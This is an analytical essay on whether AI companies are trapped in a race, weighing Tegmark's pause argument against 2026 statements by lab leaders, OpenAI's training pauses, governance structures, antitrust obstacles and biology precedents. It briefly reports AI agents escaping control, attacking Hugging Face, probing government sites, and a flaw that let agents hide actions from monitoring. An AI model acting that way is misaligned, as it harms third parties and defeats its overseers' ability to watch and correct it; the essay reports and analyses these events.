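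Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei left the limits on speed to the second, which requires the whole industry. This division fits Tegmark's argument quite well, because a company loses much less ground to competitors by inviting evaluators in than by training more slowly. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Musk had also signed the pause letter, but Mowshowitz had noticed that Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing from the July list.

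In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei would not welcome a pause even if somebody else arranged it, which matters more for Tegmark's claim than whether he thinks one is feasible. The reasons he gave were the benefits of AI, his belief that people can build it safely, and the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first. He wants rules that slow down every company, including Anthropic, and he wants America to keep restricting chip exports to China while it negotiates. He would not worry about who builds AI first if he believed, as Tegmark does, that the companies and countries are in a suicide race.

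Amodei and Pachocki also deny being strictly trapped by competition. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". If they mean it, each company continues partly because its leaders judge the danger manageable, and competition better explains how fast they build AI than why they build it at all. If they don't mean it, or if their investors would overrule them, Tegmark's explanation is stronger than they admit.

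### Reading 2026 back into 2023

These statements fit Tegmark's account better than anything AI leaders said publicly in 2023. But they came three years later, after the people making them had seen much stronger models and an actual attack by AI agents. Amodei, at least, doesn't claim to have wanted a pause all along. He wrote in September that the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei was running a leading lab when the pause letter appeared, and he objects to the idea itself and doesn't cite his rivals' behaviour.

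Pachocki's memories support Tegmark's claim more strongly. In mid-2023, after a project on training models to reason produced its first promising results, he and a colleague spent the night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves. They wondered how to alert people. So at least one senior researcher at OpenAI was privately alarmed within months of the pause letter. But Pachocki doesn't say he wanted to stop, and scientists are often alarmed by their work yet eager to continue it.

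Later events have supported Tegmark's remark to Fridman, that Altman and Hassabis wanted to slow down once things got scary, more than his report to The Guardian. Things did get scary, and Altman started talking about pacing. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in her comment on the July letter that Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down. But someone who wanted to slow down later, when it became necessary, could still have been fully enthusiastic about racing in 2023.

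### Is the talk sincere?

According to The Next Web, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the July letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." A chief executive loses nothing by calling for everyone to slow down as long as nobody has the power to make it happen, and the call can be good publicity.

A limit on everyone's speed can also be good business for whoever is in front, because it tends to preserve the existing order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit, Axios reported in December. Karpf, who agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are producing a race to the bottom, observed that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Huxiu's commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly, "We mustn't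 let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us") makes a Chinese version of the argument. It argues that a country trying to catch up never will if it slows down, and that international standards and audits would turn the leaders' position into law. It adds that when somebody says both that his own lab must be fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will ever happen.

Sinofsky's objection is the weakest of these, because whether a company can usefully stop alone is the point in dispute. A sincere leader caught in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing just as an insincere one would. The charge of self-interest is harder to answer, but it doesn't prove as much as Sacks needs it to, since a company in the lead can both fear the technology and profit from a speed limit. The charge also explains some signatures better than others. The 330 people at OpenAI who signed had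 no reason to protect Anthropic's lead, though they might have had reason to protect all the big labs from newcomers. And 267 of the original signers withheld their names, so they weren't seeking personal credit.

Giving up money or position would be better evidence of sincerity. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and in November he disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). How strong the delay is as evidence depends on its length and on what rivals did in the meantime. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, made a clearer sacrifice. He decided to quit the industry over the race to build self-improving systems, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and he thought that things could be out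 of control by the end of 2027. His sincerity is hard to doubt, but he was an employee, and Tegmark's claim was about the people who run the companies.

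## What companies and governments did when asked to slow down

No leading lab paused in 2023. On 13 April, the day Fridman released episode 371, Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but this had already been its plan. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released it in December. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the publication of the pause letter, which he signed. He announced the company in July and released its first model in November. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have barely affected Musk, who had no model near that level, and would have given him six months to catch up.

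These refusals are weak evidence about whether a company could have paused alone, because none of these companies tried at the time. OpenAI tried in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks from late July, and again after another agent escaped on 20 September, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The first halt covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the models closest to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The second halt covered its most capable models and ended on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security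 overhaul* (2026), so it lasted at most eleven days. Excluding the largest run, the two pauses totalled less than four weeks.

Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). The claim that "no company can pause alone" is therefore false if taken literally.

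Tegmark's claim was about giving up ground to rivals, though, and OpenAI gave up little that outsiders can measure. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses. Five days later it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That may be true, but the company was arguing for shared rules at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the competitive harm.

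OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop. A company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, angry governments and nervous customers, whatever its rivals do. The danger came from OpenAI's own systems, so stopping alone reduced it. The pause letter made the harder request that companies stop while their products were working and selling well, because of a harm that would fall on everybody.

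Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, said in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. An airline that grounds a faulty type of aircraft is acting in its own commercial interest, since few people would board it. If customers and regulators treated AI failures in the same way, more pauses would be in AI companies' commercial interest too.

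The pauses are therefore weak evidence against Tegmark. A proper test would be a halt of several months during which a rival clearly pulled ahead. OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Altman also talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs, according to a Bloomberg story cited by Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). By early December the labs had not agreed on one.

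### Could shareholders replace a cautious leader?

Tegmark's argument depended on the claim that shareholders would replace any executive who stopped. That claim was weak even in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of them at its parent company, Alphabet. Outside shareholders could not have removed Zuckerberg for pausing, and they could have removed Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, only with the founders' help. The argument fitted Microsoft much better, because votes there are proportional to shares.

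OpenAI's investors had no vote on its leadership either, because a nonprofit board controlled the company. The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

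Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, though people often tell this as the story of a cautious board beaten by money. The crisis is also nearly the reverse of Tegmark's scenario, since the board removed a leader who was pressing ahead, and staff and investors brought him back. But it does support a broader version of Tegmark's premise, which is that the people who supply a lab's money and labour can overrule whoever holds the formal power by threatening to leave. A chief executive who ordered a long pause might face the same threat even without a shareholder vote.

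Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control. Fortune described it in October, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

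Investors who dislike a slowdown at Anthropic can't vote Amodei out, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would hurt employees paid in stock and make it more expensive to raise money. The directors chosen by the trust could remove him, but the trustees have no direct shareholding to protect. OpenAI's nonprofit also kept full control over safety and security decisions when the company restructured, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI has said it will not go public this year while it continues its safety work.

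Where founders or a nonprofit hold the votes, shareholders can't remove a lab's leader, so the remaining pressure to race comes mostly from the fear of losing ground to rivals. That fear is reasonable, because a lab that falls behind loses customers, then the revenue to train its next model, and perhaps its best researchers. But the leader can still choose to accept those losses.

### Obstacles to a joint slowdown

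On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The suit may well fail, because similar public statements are not obviously an agreement. But it illustrates a real difficulty with Tegmark's remedy, since a pause coordinated between companies looks a lot like a cartel, in which competitors agree to supply less.

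Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A government can avoid the problem by imposing the limits itself, but the Trump administration did not want to. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, according to Axios, because China wouldn't. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Tegmark had hoped that governments would supply the outside pressure, but Bessent described the same trap between countries and used it as a reason to keep racing.

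Later that month, Trump gave a different reason for not slowing down. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Judging by the models of racing states and firms, a country with a large lead can slow down for a while without losing it, so if Trump was right about the lead, Bessent was wrong to say that America couldn't pause. Condon reports that in the same week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. The agreement falls far short of limiting the pace of AI development, but it gives the two governments a starting point.

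Three major proposals to regulate AI were before Congress at the start of December, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

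Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluator METR estimated in November that the length of software task an AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the length would double five more times before the measures started, reaching 32 times today's.

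The companies made more progress on inspection than on slowing down. Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, who would get offices, badges and laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. One lab moved first and its main rival promised to follow within days, as players in an assurance game are supposed to do. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, Reuters reported. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

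METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. If that was the real reason, competition also limited what outsiders could learn about the race.

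On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wanted to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

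Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score, so labs would keep competing in ways the agreement didn't measure.

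An exchange of figures between the two leading labs is progress, and nothing like it followed the pause letter. But a limit with no specific number and no one to enforce it has not yet slowed anyone down.

### The precedents from biology

Tegmark took some of his optimism about coordination from biology. According to Video Highlight, he said that biologists paused gene editing in the 1970s because it was unpredictable and might mean losing control over our species. They in fact paused recombinant DNA work, which joins DNA from different organisms, mainly because they feared that a laboratory bacterium carrying a tumour virus's genes or a new resistance to antibiotics might escape and infect people.

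The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had already put off one such experiment of his own in 1971, after another scientist objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

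The moratorium on gene splicing was broadly what the pause letter asked for: a short halt, shared safety rules, and then a restart. It began with one person stopping alone. But most of the researchers worked at universities and depended on public grants, so their funders could enforce the rules. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Nobody stood to lose an industry by waiting, and no government thought its security depended on splicing genes first. The moratorium was more like OpenAI's pauses in 2026, when a laboratory stopped to fix its containment, than a halt to the whole race.

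Restraint has lasted longer on human cloning and germline editing (changing embryos' genes in ways their descendants would inherit). Dozens of countries forbid both. The line is easy to draw because a doctor either implants such an embryo or doesn't, and there has never been much of a market for either practice. AI has no such clear line, since the labs can't yet agree on how to measure a model's strength, and each slightly stronger model is useful and sells.

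China's treatment of He Jiankui, whom Tegmark apparently remembered as a cloner, supports Tegmark's argument less than it first seems. In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A year later a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos. China acted only after the children were born. Unlike a ban on editing babies, a ban on building uncontrollable AI could not survive a single violation if Tegmark is right about the suicide race.

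### Does blaming Moloch excuse the racers?

Critics of the pause letter objected to this way of talking before Tegmark used the word "Moloch" on the podcast. On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, who had written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, an influential critique of large language models, published a reply to the letter. They denied that the race was a preordained path on which people could choose only their speed. They called it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and wanted regulators to hold companies to account for existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers.

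This explanation doesn't contradict Tegmark's, because he also thought that companies raced for profit. The disagreement is about what the word "decisions" implies. A company under heavy pressure can still make decisions, and the people who make them are responsible for at least the choices that the pressure doesn't determine.

Lobbying is one choice companies have made. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, wrote in September that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, Axios reported. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states for mandatory outside audits.

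Opposing a state audit requirement is harder to blame on Moloch than racing is. A company in a prisoner's dilemma races because it can't bind its rivals, so it should welcome a rule that binds them all. If it fights the rule, either it would rather race or it objects to that particular rule. OpenAI could have had such an objection, since a company may reasonably prefer one national standard to differing state laws, and Altman has said he would welcome a federal framework. But there was no federal framework, and competition doesn't require a company to defeat a state audit requirement when doing so leaves everyone without a mandatory audit in the meantime.

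Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. But Hubinger also thought Anthropic was trying its best, and he did not resign. The two men seem to have similar fears but chose differently, so the trap can't have determined their choices.

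Anthropic can presumably replace one researcher, and Hubinger may do more good by staying, but Coxon's departure wasn't futile. Amodei, Altman and Musk made their public calls within days of it. Although nobody can prove that he caused them, the timing seems to weaken the usual argument that one person's refusal changes nothing.

Boeree argues that changing the rules of the competition matters more than blaming the competitors, and in her TED talk she asked for leaders willing to turn the AI race into a competition over safety. A researcher in alignment and game theory, commenting on her forum post about the talk, approved of nearly all of it but doubted her appeal to willing leaders. The commenter wrote that willingness might not help at all, because leaders who tried "would just get fired". How much freedom leaders have to refuse, and what they would lose by refusing, matter more than their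 willingness.

The commenter's point is good in general, but the threat of dismissal is a weaker excuse for leaders whose positions are more secure. Hassabis works for a company that other people control, but Zuckerberg answers to almost nobody, and Amodei and his co-founders designed their own protection from shareholders.

Alexander's fish farmers can be caught in a trap and still deserve blame. Once hundreds of farms have switched off their filters, it would be harsh to blame one owner for not running his at a loss, but it would be fair to blame him for speaking at the town hall against a law requiring everyone to run one, or for being the first to switch his off.
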